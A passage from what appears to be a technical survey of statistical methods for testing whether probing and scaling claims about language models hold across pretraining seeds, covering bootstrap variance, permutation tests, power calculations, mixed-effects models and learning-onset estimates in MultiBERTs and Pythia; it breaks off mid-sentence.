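With 25 runs and 10,000 words, the table holds 250,000 scores, and it is tempting to resample them one by one. This would be badly wrong, because all 10,000 scores in a column come from the same run. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, worked out how wrong. Let σ_A² be the variance between runs, σ_C² the variance between words, and σ_E² the variance of whatever is left, including words that are hard only for some runs. With *s* runs and *n* words, the true variance of the overall average and the variance that a naive bootstrap finds are roughly

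$$\text{true: } \frac{\sigma_A^2}{s} + \frac{\sigma_C^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{sn} \qquad\qquad \text{naive: } \frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_C^2 + \sigma_E^2}{sn}$$

In the example, the naive method understates the variance from pretraining seeds by a factor of 10,000, so that part of the error bar is 100 times too short.

Drawing rows and columns separately, as the Multi-Bootstrap does, avoids this error but is not exact either, and McCullagh proved in 2000 that no bootstrap can be exact for a table of this kind. Owen shows that drawing rows and columns separately counts the leftover variance about three times, so the interval is slightly too wide when the other two terms dominate. When the leftover variance dominates, the estimated variance can be up to three times too large.

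The overcount grows with the number of factors. Owen and Eckles (2011), in *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order*, show that with three crossed factors the method counts the three-way interaction about seven times. Using it to resample initial weights, data orders and test words from a grid like Yang and Park's would cause this overcount. Their results suggest that the interaction between weights and order may be large.

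### Fixed baselines, pairs and independent runs

What the researcher resamples depends on how the two sides of her comparison relate to each other. Sellam and colleagues distinguish three designs.

| Design | What each round draws | Probing example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | Runs of one recipe, and test words | Do probes on the MultiBERTs beat a published score from a single other model? |
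| Paired | One set of runs, used on both sides, and test words | Is part of speech easier to read from layer 5 than from layer 11 of the same runs? |
| Unpaired | A separate set of runs for each side, and one shared set of test words | Do two recipes with different architectures give different probe scores? |

The fixed-baseline design is the weakest. Sellam and colleagues used it to compare their reproductions with Google's original BERT on SQuAD 2.0, and found that the reproductions scored 1.9 to 2.9 percentage points higher, with 95% confidence. That interval reflects how precisely the 25 runs estimate their own average. It doesn't account for variation in the original recipe, because there is only one original checkpoint. If new runs of the original recipe varied as much as the reproductions do, the seed error in a comparison of the two recipes would be about five times the seed error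 in the average of the 25 runs.

Pairing removes the variation that both sides share. If each side has a standard deviation of σ across seeds and the two sides correlate at ρ, the difference within a pair has a variance of

$$2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

With ρ = 0.75, the variance of the difference is a quarter of what it would be for independent runs. To count as paired, the two sides must share a run. Two models of different architectures that both use seed 3 are not a pair, because they cannot start from the same weights. For an unpaired comparison, the Multi-Bootstrap assumes that ρ is zero. This is cautious unless the two sides are negatively correlated, which Sellam and colleagues see little reason to expect.

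### A worked case: pronouns and occupations

Sellam and colleagues demonstrate the method on a two-layer network that decides which person a pronoun refers to. The network reads the activations of a frozen BERT model, so it is a probe in the sense used here, although not a linear one. They trained it on OntoNotes and tested it on Winogender, a set of 720 sentences built from 60 occupation terms. For example, if a sentence says that an engineer told a client that she would be late, the network has to decide whether "she" is the engineer.

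They report accuracy and a bias score. The bias score is the correlation, across the 60 occupations, between the network's tendency to link an occupation with one gender and that occupation's gender balance in US labour statistics. A bias score near 1 means the network's choices closely follow the statistics, and a score near 0 means they don't.

For each of the 25 MultiBERTs, they trained five of these networks. Accuracy was nearly the same in every pretraining run, at 62.6 ± 1.2%, but the bias score ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. A researcher with a single run could therefore have reported either almost no occupational bias or a strong bias, and could not have seen from the accuracy that the result depended on the run.

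They then tested whether counterfactual data augmentation, which randomly swaps male and female pronouns in the training text, reduces the bias. They continued pretraining each of the 25 models on this text for 50,000 steps. Bias scores then ranged from 0.0 to 0.4, which overlaps with the earlier range. But the paired design applies because each treated model can be compared with its own untreated version. The average bias score fell by 0.162, from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001). Accuracy changed by −0.004 (p = 0.210).

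Sellam and colleagues also pretrained 25 new models from scratch on the altered text, for two million steps each. These have no partners among the existing models, so the comparison with the 25 treated models is unpaired. The bias score was lower again, but the strength of the evidence depends on what the bootstrap resamples:

| Resampled | Change in bias score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining runs only | −0.070 | 0.005 |
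| Occupations only | −0.067 | 0.053 |
| Both | −0.064 | 0.132 |

(The change itself shifts slightly, probably because a correlation is not a simple average and resampling can move it.)

Resampling only the runs tests whether new runs of both recipes would show the same gap on these 60 occupations, which is very likely. Resampling only the occupations tests whether the same 50 models would show the gap on other occupations, which is less clear. A claim that full retraining reduces occupational bias in general requires the gap to hold for both new runs and new occupations, and the two sources of error add up.

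The published numbers allow a rough check. If the bootstrap distributions are normal, p = 0.005 for a change of 0.070 implies a standard error of 0.027 from the runs, and p = 0.053 for a change of 0.067 implies 0.041 from the occupations. The combined standard error is √(0.027² + 0.041²), or about 0.050. A change of 0.064 is then 1.3 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.10. The reported value is a little higher, which may reflect the overcounted interaction that Owen describes.

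The occupations are the larger source of error. By the same calculation, doubling the number of runs per recipe would cut the standard error from 0.050 to about 0.046, while doubling the number of occupations would cut it to 0.040. Even with unlimited runs, the p-value would be roughly 0.05 if the effect size stayed the same. Writing sentences for 60 more occupations would also cost far less than another 25 pretraining runs.

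### How much comes from the small network?

The spread in the bias scores combines the effects of the pretraining seed and the probe seed. Sellam and colleagues separated the two by averaging the scores of the five networks on each BERT. The 25 averages had a standard deviation of 0.11. They then drew random sets of five networks from the whole pool, regardless of BERT, and averaged their scores. If pretraining made no difference, these averages would vary as much as the per-BERT averages. Their standard deviation was 0.05, so most of the variation comes from pretraining.

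As a rough estimate from these two figures, using the previous section's variance-components model and allowing for rounding, the pretraining seed accounts for at least two thirds of the variance in a single bias score.

As a second check, they took five of the BERTs and trained 25 more small networks on each. Four of the five gave similar bias scores, but seed 1 scored higher. A Multi-Bootstrap comparison of seed 0 (0.368) with seed 1 (0.571) gave a difference of 0.203 and p = 0.009. This compares two artifacts, and it supports the claim that these two checkpoints differ. The evidence is weaker if they ran the test because seed 1 was an outlier. Five models form ten possible pairs, and multiplying the p-value by ten to correct for this gives 0.09.

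### What happens with three or five runs

The bootstrap resamples only the observed runs, which makes its intervals too narrow when there are few runs, for two reasons. First, it treats the spread of the observed runs as the spread of the whole population, which understates the standard error by a factor of √((*n*−1)/*n*) for *n* runs. Second, a plain 95% bootstrap interval uses the normal distribution's multiplier of 1.96, while a t-test uses a larger one to allow for uncertainty in the estimated spread. The t-test multiplier is 2.78 for five runs and 4.30 for three.

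The table shows how often a nominal 95% interval would contain the true average if seed effects were normally distributed and the test set were very large. It also gives the smallest one-sided p-value that a permutation test can produce.

| Runs per recipe | Bootstrap interval contains the true average | Smallest p, unpaired | Smallest p, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 85% | 0.004 | 0.031 |
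| 10 | 90% | 0.000005 | 0.001 |
| 25 | 93% | Negligible | Negligible |

The figure for three runs arises because a percentile interval from three runs stretches from the lowest run to the highest, so it misses the true average when all three fall on the same side of it, which happens one time in four. Overcounting the interaction widens the interval, but with thousands of test words this effect is much too small to compensate.

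Researchers in other fields have studied how statistical methods perform with few runs. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, checked how often bootstrapped 95% intervals miss the true value at different numbers of seeds. With one way of combining results, the miss rate reached the intended 5% only with more than 100 seeds. *Quantifying Performance Changes with Effect Size Confidence Intervals* (2020) compared methods for software benchmarks, where separately compiled programs correspond to runs. A formula-based interval did better than the bootstrap with about 2 to 20 programs, and beyond that there was no practical difference. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) used both a t-test and a bootstrap to compare two algorithms with five seeds each. Both found a difference, but the paper cautions that the bootstrap relies on a sample large enough to represent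 the underlying distribution.

Sellam and colleagues run into this limit in one of their own examples. They compared five of the MultiBERTs after one million and two million training steps. Accuracy on MNLI rose from 0.837 to 0.844, and the paired Multi-Bootstrap gave p < 0.001, but five pairs are too few to justify a p-value that small. If all five runs improve, every resample of those runs also improves, so resampling the runs alone would give a p-value of zero whatever the size of the improvement. The longer training probably does help on MNLI, but if each run were equally likely to improve or get worse, all five would improve with a probability of about 0.031.

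### Permutation tests

A permutation test can account for seeds by treating each training run as one observation. Suppose a researcher has five runs of an old recipe and five of a new one. If the recipe makes no difference, the labels "old" and "new" are arbitrary, and all 252 ways to split the ten runs into two groups of five are equally likely. The researcher computes the difference between the groups for every split. The p-value is the share of splits with a difference at least as large as the real one, so it can't be lower than 1/252, or about 0.004. With three runs of each recipe, there are only 20 splits, and the smallest possible p-value is 0.05.

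For paired runs, she flips the signs of the differences instead. If the intervention has no effect, each pair's difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, so three pairs allow 2³ = 8 sign patterns and five pairs allow 32. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/8 with three pairs and 1/32 with five, so three pairs can't reach the 0.05 level however large and consistent the effect. All these figures are for one-sided tests. A two-sided test doubles the p-values, so the smallest with five pairs is 0.0625, which also misses 0.05.

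A released suite can help a researcher who can train only a few models. If she trains three by the MultiBERTs recipe with one change and compares them with the 25 published runs, there are 3,276 ways to choose three runs from 28. The smallest possible p-value in a one-sided permutation test is then 0.0003, compared with 0.05 for three runs against three. The comparison is valid only if her recipe matches the published one in everything else.

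T-tests need care when group sizes differ this much. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) describes regulators comparing 1,664 telephone repair times with 23 others. Both sets were skewed by a few very long repairs. The permutation test gave p = 0.017, but the standard t-test gave p = 0.0045. A few bad runs, like the two outliers among the 410-million-parameter Pythia models, would also skew a set of probe scores. T-tests are much less sensitive to skew when the groups are about equal in size.

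Permuting the runs keeps the test words fixed, so the result holds only for those words. In the pronoun case, this would be the row with p = 0.005. A researcher with few runs and few test items needs to account for the items separately or limit her claim to the items she has.

### How many runs are enough?

A standard formula gives the number of runs needed per group to detect a true difference Δ when scores have a standard deviation of σ across seeds:

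$$n \;\approx\; 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

For a two-sided test at the 5% level, *z*_{α/2} is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, *z_β* is 0.84. Detecting a difference of one standard deviation then takes 2 × 2.8², or about 16 runs per group. Detecting half a standard deviation takes 63 runs per group, and detecting two takes four. A t-test needs one or two more runs per group than the formula gives, because the formula uses the normal distribution.

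The formula gives the smallest difference between two recipes that a test can reliably detect when each recipe has as many runs as a released suite. This difference is 0.8 standard deviations with 25 runs per recipe, as in the MultiBERTs. It is about 1.3 with ten runs, as in PolyPythias, and about 1.8 with five, as in Mistral.

Pairing considerably reduces the number of pretraining runs needed. Detecting a difference of one standard deviation takes about 16 × (1 − ρ) pairs, where ρ is the correlation between the two sides. A correlation of 0.5 therefore cuts the number of pairs to eight, or about ten with a t-test. If the intervention needs no further pretraining, as when a researcher compares two layers of the same models, ten pretraining runs are enough, whereas an unpaired design would need more than 30.

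All of these figures depend on σ, which a few runs measure poorly. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned the same 36-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek with three seeds, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The standard deviation is 4.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.3 to 27.7. Using 4.4 and 90% power, they calculated that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per group, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. Both were more than they could run. At the two ends of their interval for σ, the same formula gives three seeds per group or about 400 for the larger effect, so a three-seed pilot can show that seed variance is a problem without showing how many seeds would solve it.

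(These were fine-tuning seeds, which are far cheaper to vary than pretraining seeds.)

### Mixed-effects models

Instead of resampling, a researcher can model each source of variation explicitly. A mixed-effects model contains fixed effects, such as which recipe produced a model, and random effects, which it treats as draws from a larger population. For a probing study, the score of one run on one word could be

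$$y \;=\; \beta + \beta_c\,[\text{new recipe}] + a_{\text{run}} + b_{\text{word}} + \varepsilon$$

The term in square brackets is 1 for runs of the new recipe and 0 otherwise, so β_c is the difference the researcher wants to test. She uses a likelihood-ratio test, which compares the model fitted with and without β_c. If the model without β_c fits the data much worse, she rejects the hypothesis that the recipes are equal.

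Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, recommend this approach for comparing language-processing systems. Their basic model has a random effect for each test sentence, which corresponds to *b* above and accounts for several versions of a system being tested on the same sentences. A comparison of pretraining recipes also needs the run effect *a*. Without it, the model mistakenly treats a run's scores on 10,000 words as 10,000 independent pieces of evidence about the recipe, as the naive bootstrap does.

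*DECoVaC* (2019) includes the seed as an effect and nests reruns within each seed, since training twice from the same seed can still give different results on parallel hardware.

Mixed-effects models can test whether the difference between systems depends on properties of the test data, which the Multi-Bootstrap doesn't address directly. Hagmann and colleagues use them this way, with properties such as how rare the words are. Since Pythia runs disagree most on rare tokens, a prober could use such a model to test whether a gap between two recipes holds for rare words as well as common ones.

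They also compute a reliability coefficient, the share of total variance that comes from differences between sentences rather than from the training set-up or leftover noise. By one convention, values below 50% are poor and values above 90% are excellent. The coefficient is easy to misread in a probing study, because adding some very easy and some very hard words to the test set raises it even if the runs vary as much as before.

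With few runs, mixed-effects models have the same weakness as the bootstrap. The usual likelihood-ratio test is accurate only for large samples, and five runs are a small sample no matter how many words each one labels. In the simplest balanced case, correcting for the small sample makes the test equivalent to a t-test on each run's average score. For a single comparison of two recipes on a large test set, that t-test is easier to run and check.

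### Testing many layers and tasks

A typical probing study compares two recipes at 12 layers on seven tasks, which makes 84 comparisons. If the recipes were identical, testing each comparison at the 5% level would produce about four false positives on average. Also testing every checkpoint of a training curve or every test item would produce more.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/84, or 0.0006. A permutation test comparing five runs with five cannot produce a p-value below 0.004, so no result could pass after correcting for more than 12 tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false positives among the reported findings. Results with a p-value of 0.004 can pass, but only if at least seven of the 84 tests reach that value.

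A better option for probes is to permute the runs once for all the tests together. For each way of splitting the runs, the researcher computes a standardised difference for all 84 combinations of layer and task, and records the largest. She then compares each real difference with these largest values. The method is less strict than Bonferroni because it accounts for neighbouring layers giving similar results. The smallest possible p-value also stays at 0.004, no matter how many layers and tasks she includes.

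P-values of exactly zero cause particular trouble here, because zero times 84 is still zero. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) notes that many software packages return such values when they sample permutations at random instead of going through all of them. The remedy is to count the real data as one of the permutations. If *b* of *w* random permutations give a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

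$$\frac{b+1}{w+1}$$

*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that a permutation test is exact, under certain conditions on how the permutations are drawn, if one is added to both the count of extreme results and the number of permutations when computing the p-value. The same correction makes sense for bootstrap p-values. If none of 1,000 bootstrap rounds gives a negative difference, the p-value is then about 0.001. Multiplying it by 84 to correct for multiple comparisons gives 0.084, which is not significant.

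The number of rounds also matters when a p-value is near the significance threshold. The p-value of 0.053 in the pronoun case came from 1,000 rounds, so resampling alone gives it a standard error of about 0.007. A new random draw could easily give 0.046. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* recommends 10,000 rounds for routine use and more for borderline results. Once the probes have labelled the test words, extra rounds take very little compute.

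Selecting the best result before testing is another form of multiple comparison. If a researcher compares two recipes using the best layer for each, she has to repeat the selection in every bootstrap round or permutation. Otherwise, the test will ignore the luck involved in the choice. Picking the best seed creates the same problem. Hagmann and colleagues found that the published scores of BART+R3F, a method for fine-tuning a text summariser, were the maximum over runs from ten random seeds. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the recipe's mean.

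## Do claims about when a model learns something hold across seeds?

Training BERT or a small Pythia model from a new seed has little effect on the general timetable of learning. Across seeds, probes for grammar improve fastest over roughly the same steps, and common grammatical categories settle long before knowledge of people and organisations. The step at which a model acquires a particular skill varies much more. Some small Pythia runs never learn to continue a repeated list of numbers, while others of the same size do.

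### The order of learning

In 2019, Naomi Saphra and Adam Lopez compared the hidden vectors of an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, with several sets of labels during training. The network learned part of speech before topic. Cheng-Han Chiang and colleagues (2020) and Zeyu Liu and colleagues (2021) probed checkpoints of ALBERT and RoBERTa, two variants of BERT. According to Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, both groups found that scores rise faster on syntactic tasks than on world knowledge or reasoning, across training text from different domains.

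These studies followed individual models through training. Their agreement is encouraging, because an LSTM, an ALBERT and a RoBERTa come from separate runs. But it doesn't show how much the timing varies between runs of the same recipe. Measuring that requires several seeds.

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues tested five seeds, using the BERT runs described earlier. Probe scores rose most steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, within the first 0.5% of training. Scores for part of speech and topic came within 10% of their final values in that period. Scores for grammatical relations and coreference kept rising until about step 100,000, and those for named entities improved even after that. Sentiment and natural language inference scores had a second, smaller rise after step 100,000.

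The same pattern appeared within tasks. Scores for determiners, pronouns, times and numbers levelled off early, while scores for nouns, people and organisations kept rising. English has few pronouns, so a model can learn them quickly, but new names keep appearing in the training data. The older claim that syntax comes before world knowledge therefore broadly holds, although topic, which is not syntactic, settled earlier than grammatical relations.

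They also fitted probes to news and magazine text and tested them on telephone conversations and web pages. Scores were lower, but the steep rise came at the same steps.

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues don't report the order of tasks for each seed. The gap between part of speech and named entities is so wide that their order very probably holds in every run. Part of speech and topic are close enough that they could swap places. A direct check would count the seeds in which one task comes before the other. If both orders were equally likely, all five seeds would agree one time in sixteen.

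Van der Wal and colleagues saw the same steep rise in Pythia and write that it occurs at the same time as in BERT. The timing matches in training steps but not in the amount of text processed. A Pythia step processes about 2.1 million tokens and a BERT step at most about 131,000, so by step 10,000 a Pythia model has processed at least 16 times as much text.

### Many checkpoints, one run

A curve with 100 checkpoints looks like plenty of data. But a run that scores above its recipe's average at step 50,000 will probably also do so at step 51,000, since its weights have barely changed. Suppose that the scores at *m* checkpoints each vary between runs with variance σ², and that any two checkpoints of a run correlate at ρ. The average over the checkpoints then has variance

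$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\bigl(1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr)$$

With 100 checkpoints and ρ = 0.9, the variance of the mean is 0.90σ². The 100 checkpoints provide about as much information about the recipe as 1.1 independent runs. A t-test that treats them as independent uses a standard error about 9.5 times too small.

A bootstrap for training curves therefore has to resample whole runs, keeping each run's checkpoints together. For each resample, the researcher recomputes the reported statistic, such as the average curve or the median onset. The warnings about three or five runs apply here too.

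If a shaded band is made from 95% intervals computed separately at each checkpoint, each interval covers the true average at its checkpoint 95% of the time, but the band covers the full curve less often. Looking for the first step at which two bands separate is a form of multiple testing, because it involves comparing them at many checkpoints.

### Estimating onset seed by seed

Onset is the first training step at which a property can be decoded above a stated threshold, and the choice of threshold can change which task seems to come first. Probes on untrained BERT models already reach a macro-F1 above 60% on part of speech and coreference. Suppose scores rise from 0.60 to 0.90 on task A and from 0.10 to 0.90 on task B. If onset means reaching 90% of the final score, the threshold is 0.81 for both tasks, which task A reaches after 70% of its improvement and task B after 89%. Task A would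 therefore seem to come first even if both tasks always completed the same share of their improvement at the same step. Setting the threshold at a fixed share of the improvement over the untrained model's score removes this bias.

Another approach looks for a bend in the curve. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, a study of how BERT acquires grammar, define the break point of a score *f* as

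$$\text{break}(f,\Delta) \;=\; \arg\max_t \;\bigl[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)\bigr] - \bigl[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)\bigr]$$

The break is the step at which the next gain in score exceeds the previous gain by the most. If scores taken every 5,000 steps from step 5,000 to step 30,000 are 0.20, 0.21, 0.23, 0.45, 0.52 and 0.53, the break is at step 15,000, just before the jump from 0.23 to 0.45. The formula gives a step for any curve, even a smooth one, so a researcher also has to check that the jump is large.

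*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) estimates the onset of induction heads by fitting connected straight lines to each run. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help the model repeat what followed it. The paper trains three seeds for each of six combinations of batch size and context length, and the 95% intervals for the onset are narrow in all six. A formula based on batch size and context length also predicts the onset well for every seed.

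Once each seed has its own onset, the median and range describe the recipe. The mean is less suitable because it can't include seeds that never reach the chosen level. Suppose seven of ten runs reach it at steps 3,000, 4,000, 5,000, 6,000, 8,000, 9,000 and 12,000, and three never do. The mean of those seven is about 6,700 steps, which makes the recipe look faster than it is. The median of all ten, counting the failures as later than any success, is 8,500 steps.

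Checkpoint spacing limits the precision of onset estimates to about 1,000 steps for most of a Pythia run. When Kishino and colleagues downloaded the 410-million-parameter runs in 2025, seeds 2, 6 and 9 were each missing one checkpoint. The probe also adds noise. In Reblitz-Richardson's experiment, changing only the split of the labelled pairs moved the onset by 3,000 steps. Fitting several probes to each run and taking their median onset reduces this noise.

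### What an average curve hides

Suppose ten runs each jump from 50% to 90% accuracy in a single step, the first at step 2,000, the second at step 3,000, and so on until the tenth at step 11,000. The average over the ten runs looks like this:

| Step | Runs that have jumped | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 54% | 12.6 |
| 4,000 | 3 | 62% | 19.3 |
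| 6,000 | 5 | 70% | 21.1 |
| 8,000 | 7 | 78% | 19.3 |
| 11,000 | 10 | 90% | 0 |

The average score climbs by 4 points per 1,000 steps, although no run scores between 50% and 90%. A reader who saw only this curve would conclude that the model learns gradually. The average also gives a misleading estimate of onset. With Δ set to 1,000 steps, the break formula puts the average's break at step 1,000, where the earliest run breaks, but the mean of the ten individual breaks is step 5,500.

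The median at each step, by contrast, stays at 50% until step 5,000 and reaches 90% by step 7,000, so it correctly suggests a sharp change but doesn't show how widely the runs differ in timing.

The simplest remedy is to plot every run. If there are too many runs to plot, the researcher can shift each curve so that its onset falls at zero and then average the curves. In the example, this recovers the 40-point jump. But aligning noisy curves at their largest jumps will produce a jump in the average even if the runs contain no real jump. She can avoid this by finding the onsets on half of the test words and plotting the scores on the other half.

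When seeds differ widely in the middle of training but little at the start and end, their average curve may misrepresent the individual runs. The five BERT seeds don't seem to follow this pattern, since Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found only small differences between them. The steep rise between steps 1,000 and 10,000 therefore probably occurs in the individual runs.

Averaging over many test conditions can also hide disagreement. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compares three seeds on 34 grammatical phenomena in 96 configurations each. It converts accuracy to a learning score from 0 to 1, where a 10-point difference in accuracy well above chance changes the score by about 0.2. The gap between the best and worst seed has a median of 0.020 but a mean of 0.061, because a small share of the conditions accounts for much of the disagreement. In a tenth of the conditions, the gap is at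 least 0.160, or about 8 points of accuracy. These scores measure how much each seed learned, and the timing could vary more.

### Skills that arrive abruptly

Ten real Pythia runs can behave much like the ten in the example. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave all fifty PolyPythias runs a sequence that counts from 1 to 9, starts again at 1 and stops at 8. They counted a model as having the skill if its most likely next token was 9. For each run, they looked for the first checkpoint with the right answer and placed the onset halfway between it and the previous checkpoint.

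The point at which models began to get the answer right varied from run to run at every size. Some of the smaller models never got it right, but all twenty runs at 160 and 410 million parameters did. Larger models also got there earlier on average. In the run whose curve is shown, the probability of the right answer stayed close to zero, then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. Three other tasks followed the same pattern, including one that involved working out who receives something in a sentence that names two people.

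To find the cause, Baherwani and colleagues inserted attention patterns from the first successful checkpoint into the checkpoint before it. Inserting the patterns of the 16 most influential heads recovered most of the missing performance. So a run seems to acquire the skill when the right attention patterns form, and that happens at different times for different seeds.

This is consistent with Trott's finding that previous-token heads form around step 1,000 in every Pythia seed he tested, because continuing the sequence also requires a head that copies from the earlier count. A skill that needs several components can't appear until the last one has formed, so its timing can vary more than the timing of any single component.

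Baherwani and colleagues measured each task with one prompt, which makes the onset noisier than averaging over many prompts would, though they report that their findings also hold with several prompts. They attribute the differences between seeds to the initial weights, but changing the seed in Pythia also changes the batches.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar effect across model sizes. On some tasks, runs split into a group that succeeds and a group that fails, so average accuracy can rise smoothly with size while the accuracy of individual runs jumps.

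### Abrupt syntax in BERT

Chen and colleagues tested whether BERT acquires grammar abruptly, using three seeds and a training recipe close to that of the MultiBERTs. Their probe has no weights to fit. For each type of grammatical relation, they take the attention head whose strongest link most often connects a word to its grammatical parent, such as an adjective to its noun. The share of words that these heads link correctly is the unlabeled attachment score.

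In all three seeds, this score jumped in a brief window at a consistent time, as the training loss dropped steeply. A break in accuracy on BLiMP, which tests models on grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, followed soon after. The confidence intervals around these curves come from resampling test text or BLiMP tasks, so they leave out the variation between seeds. But Chen and colleagues plot the three runs separately, and the plots show that the timing agrees but the stability of the attachment score after the jump differs between seeds.

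They then trained models with a penalty on attention between grammatically related words. The jump disappeared, and BLiMP accuracy after 100,000 steps was 0.67 ± 0.03, compared with 0.74 ± 0.02 for ordinary training. The gap is about 1.9 standard errors, based on these rounded figures. This is borderline evidence with three runs on each side, though Chen and colleagues report the difference as significant.

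The order Chen and colleagues propose, with attention structure first and grammatical ability second, is harder to confirm in other runs, because in the five MultiBERTs with intermediate checkpoints both changes appear to happen before the first checkpoint at step 20,000. The attachment score levelled off slightly earlier than in Chen and colleagues' runs, so the exact step depends on training details even when seeds agree. The early checkpoints that Müller-Eberstein and colleagues released for the same five seeds could show which change comes first.

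Across the final models of all 25 MultiBERTs, the attachment score did not predict BLiMP accuracy. Chen and colleagues report R² values of −317 for BLiMP and −2,821 for the training objective, but an ordinary regression can't give a negative R² on the data it was fitted to, so the scatter plots are better evidence. Finding no relationship in the final models doesn't refute the proposed order. A model might need only a certain amount of attention structure to learn grammar, and if all 25 runs have more than enough, the remaining differences would have no effect.

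### Training maps

Van der Wal and colleagues also looked for phases in the weights, without a probe or test set. For every checkpoint they computed statistics such as the size of the weights and the spread of their singular values, and they fitted a hidden Markov model to these statistics. The model assumes that each checkpoint is in one of a few unobserved states, each with its own typical values for the statistics. It estimates these states and the chances of moving between them. They used five states for every model size. A run's sequence of states is its training map.

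All the normal runs pass through the five states in the same order. The table shows the average step at which each change of state occurs and its spread across seeds.

| Parameters | First change | Second change | Third change | Fourth change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5,000 ± 700 | 38,000 ± 3,500 | 72,000 ± 2,200 | 108,000 ± 2,700 |
| 31M | 7,000 ± 700 | 42,000 ± 2,600 | 69,000 ± 2,100 | 104,000 ± 2,000 |
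| 70M | 6,000 ± 600 | 28,000 ± 3,100 | 58,000 ± 3,300 | 94,000 ± 2,500 |
| 160M | 2,000 ± 0 | 18,000 ± 800 | 61,000 ± 1,500 | 100,000 ± 1,600 |
| 410M | 18,000 ± 22,600 | 35,000 ± 24,100 | 73,000 ± 20,900 | 114,000 ± 4,900 |

The first four sizes are consistent, with spreads of at most 3,500 steps. At 410 million parameters, the first three changes have spreads of more than 20,000 steps. In the text, Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to the outlier runs, seeds 3 and 4, and add that this size is less consistent even without them. That explanation conflicts with the table's caption, where they write that they left those two seeds out.

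The caption is probably right. The two outlier runs never make the third change, so they contribute no step to that column, yet its spread is still 20,900. That spread must come from the eight normal runs, and a single late run could produce most of it. For example, if seven runs first changed state at step 10,000 and one at step 74,000, the average would be 18,000 and the standard deviation 22,600. The outliers may still affect the spread indirectly, because van der Wal and colleagues standardised the weight statistics across all the seeds before fitting the model.

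The text also puts the second and third changes between steps 1,000 and 10,000, but the table puts both at step 18,000 or later. Anyone citing a transition step from this paper should take it from the table.

A change of state is also weaker evidence of a learning event than a jump in a probe score, because a hidden Markov model with five states will divide even a smooth drift into segments. At 14 million parameters, the last three changes are 33,000 to 36,000 steps apart, and dividing a smooth drift would produce similarly even spacing. Most probe scores level off around step 10,000, before the second change of state at every model size.

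### Growing apart while improving

Another way to date phases of learning is to compare the seeds with one another throughout training, as Fehlauer and colleagues did. Their distance between two runs with predictions *p* and *p′* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over every possible next token *s*:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p') \;=\; \sum_s p(s)\,\log\frac{p(s)}{p'(s)}$$

They average it over contexts and over pairs of runs. The runs move apart between about steps 256 and 2,000 and then slowly come back together, even though each one keeps improving.

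Two models can both improve while their predictions grow less alike. For example, a language might have two words and two contexts, with the first word always correct. Two untrained runs give each word a probability of 0.5, so their divergence is zero and their error is 1 bit per word. Run A then learns to give the right word a probability of 0.9 in the first context, and run B learns the same in the second. Each run's average error falls to 0.58 bits, but their average divergence rises to 0.63 bits. The divergence returns to zero once each run also gives the right word 0.9 in the other context.

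Seeds that acquire the same skills at different times would therefore produce this rise and fall. Fehlauer and colleagues did not test that explanation, but it fits the varying onsets in Pythia. It can't fully explain the results for the smallest models, which end training about as far apart as they started.

The pattern also appears on BLiMP. In the MultiBERTs, Fehlauer and colleagues could see only the divergence and the slow return, because the checkpoints start too late to show the earlier part of the pattern.

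Error bars on pairwise comparisons between runs need caution because the pairs, like the checkpoints on a curve, are not independent. Five runs form ten pairs, and each run belongs to four of them.

All seeds of a recipe also share a learning-rate schedule, so a change that appears at the same step in every seed could be an effect of the schedule rather than a stage of learning. Pythia's learning rate rises from the start of training and peaks around step 2,000, just when the runs begin to come back together. Fehlauer and colleagues say this warm-up may distort the early phases. They also note that the three smallest models share a learning rate but converge differently, so the schedule can't be the only cause. In a related check on BERT, Chen and colleagues replotted their curves against how far the weights had moved instead of the number of steps, and the jumps remained. A firmer test would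 be to vary the length of the warm-up and check whether the onsets move with it.

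## Do claims about model size hold across seeds?

When researchers train several runs per size, larger models in a family usually score higher on average, on probes and on benchmarks. Claims about a dip, a plateau or a threshold in a scaling curve are less reliable, because most such curves have one run per size. A higher average also doesn't mean the larger model does better on every test item. Zhong and colleagues found that their largest BERT does worse than their smallest on at least about 4% of the items in one benchmark.

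### One run per size

A scaling curve plots a score against model size. If each point comes from a single run, the gap between two points combines the effect of size with random variation between seeds, and the two can't be separated from the curve alone.

Suppose that a larger model scores 1 point higher than a smaller one on average over all possible seeds, and that scores at each size have a standard deviation of 1 point across seeds. The difference between one run of each size then has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41 points. If seed effects follow a bell curve, the chance that *n* runs per size show the wrong order is

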